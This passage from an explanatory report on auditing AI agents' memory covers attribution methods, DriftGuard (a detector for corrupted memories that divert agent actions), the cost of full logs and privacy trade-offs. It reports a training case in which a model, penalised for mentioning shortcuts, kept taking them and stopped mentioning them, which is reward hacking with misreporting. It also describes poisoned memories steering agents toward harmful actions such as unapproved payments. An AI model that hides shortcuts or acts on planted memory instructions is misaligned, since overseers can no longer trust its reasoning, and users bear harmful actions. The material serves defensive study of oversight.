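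They also tested older methods that don't take a question. Leave-one-out ranked the right source first more often than their method with one of the small models (45% against 38%), but less often with the other two. PrefixDelta, apparently a step-by-step score like telescoping, ranked the source first at most 26% of the time but placed it in the top three in 42% to 57% of cases. It may have scored later steps, such as a customer's confirmation, above the source.

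Liu and colleagues caution that their traces describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what caused the action inside the model. Each question is labeled with only one source, and the system still chooses the wrong source about a third of the time.

### Checking memories before the agent acts

Reviewing a payment after it is made can't stop it, and replaying the agent without each memory in turn is usually too slow to do beforehand. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights to predict the results of such replays from the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories. To create the training labels, they restored agents to the point before an action and ran each one to the end of its task, once with a retrieved memory unchanged and once with any suspect instructions removed from it. The labels recorded whether the edit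 changed the next action, prevented a harmful result or a policy violation, or let the agent complete its task. Each label was the majority result of three pairs of runs.

The tests included deliberately corrupted memories, which are a risk for any agent that saves text from outside sources. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna. A memory is "diverting" if it has at least one of the recorded effects.

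| | Hospital records | Driving | MPBench (mixed attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of memories that were diverting | 6% | 11% | 4% |
| Chance that a diverting memory scores above a harmless one (AUROC) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Average precision (AUPRC) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Diverting memories found when 10% of harmless ones are flagged | 67% | 73% | 55% |

Claude Opus 5 with worked examples came second in every test, and found 53%, 56% and 40% at the same rate of false alarms.

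Even with these scores, a reviewer would have to sort through many false alerts. Of 1,000 memories like those in MPBench, about 41 would be diverting. The detector would find 23 of them and also flag 96 harmless ones, so about four in five alerts would be false.

DriftGuard rewrites the memories it flags, which added an average of 1.5 seconds per task in a test on 100 tasks, compared with 6.2 seconds for the next fastest defence. Direct replay took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard. Flagging more memories is not a safe default, because the agents' success collapsed when the threshold was so low that the system rewrote nearly every memory.

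The detector also relied on information about the situation in which the agent retrieved a memory. In the driving test, its average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.47 without the history of the run, and to 0.39 with that history in the wrong order. This suggests that a reviewer who reads stored entries out of context will struggle to tell which ones are dangerous.

DriftGuard would probably miss the drift in the accounts agent. Pan and colleagues use "drift" to mean a single memory diverting an action, and they acknowledge that their training data don't capture interactions among memories. Three pairs of runs would also almost never reveal an effect as small as 0.03.

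### Reasons the agent never wrote down

If the agent kept a reason out of its writing, neither the memory nor the log contains it. A complete state includes the model's internal vectors, but a reviewer can't read those like notes. The agent's written reasoning can help, unless training has taught the model to leave things out.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The error occurred in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's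 solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If these figures count the same shortcuts, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although it comes from one pair of runs.

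A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. Google could detect the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention because it also examined the solutions. The same problem could arise with memory files. Penalising an agent for saving worrying notes may make the notes less worrying without changing its behaviour.

### What full logs cost

The memory that works best for an agent can be much smaller than the record a reviewer needs. In Xiong and colleagues' test on hospital records, two agents used the same check, but only one deleted entries. That agent ended with 248 entries and answered 42.9% of questions correctly, while the other had 1,012 entries and answered 38.9% correctly. A full log for the first agent would also have to include every entry it deleted.

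Storing full copies of an agent's memory is usually cheap, but reading them takes a long time. If an agent saves the full text of a 5,000-word memory after each of 40 updates a day, the log grows by 200,000 words daily, which would take a person more than 13 hours to read. Saving only the differences shortens the log when the updates are small edits, but not when the agent rewrites everything. Automated searches can also require a lot of resources, as Deng and colleagues found when they traced failures through their graph.

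False alarms also take time to review. At five minutes per alert, an overseer would spend about ten hours reviewing the 119 alerts in the MPBench example and would find 23 real problems.

Protecting privacy can make an agent's past decisions harder to explain. If a customer asks a company to delete their address, removing it from the agent's current memory leaves copies in old versions, logged prompts and search results, and perhaps in summaries. The company has to erase those too, and then nobody can faithfully replay a decision that depended on the address. Liu and colleagues recommend access controls and data minimisation (keeping no more personal data than necessary). But an investigator may need months of history to find a slow drift or the origin of an old fault.

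The company can keep some evidence without keeping the text. A log entry can record that a deletion happened, when, and who requested it. The drift alert needs only the agent's earlier probability of paying without approval, 0.10, so it still works after the company erases the memory that produced that number. However, the company will have such numbers only for the questions it thought to test before the deletion.
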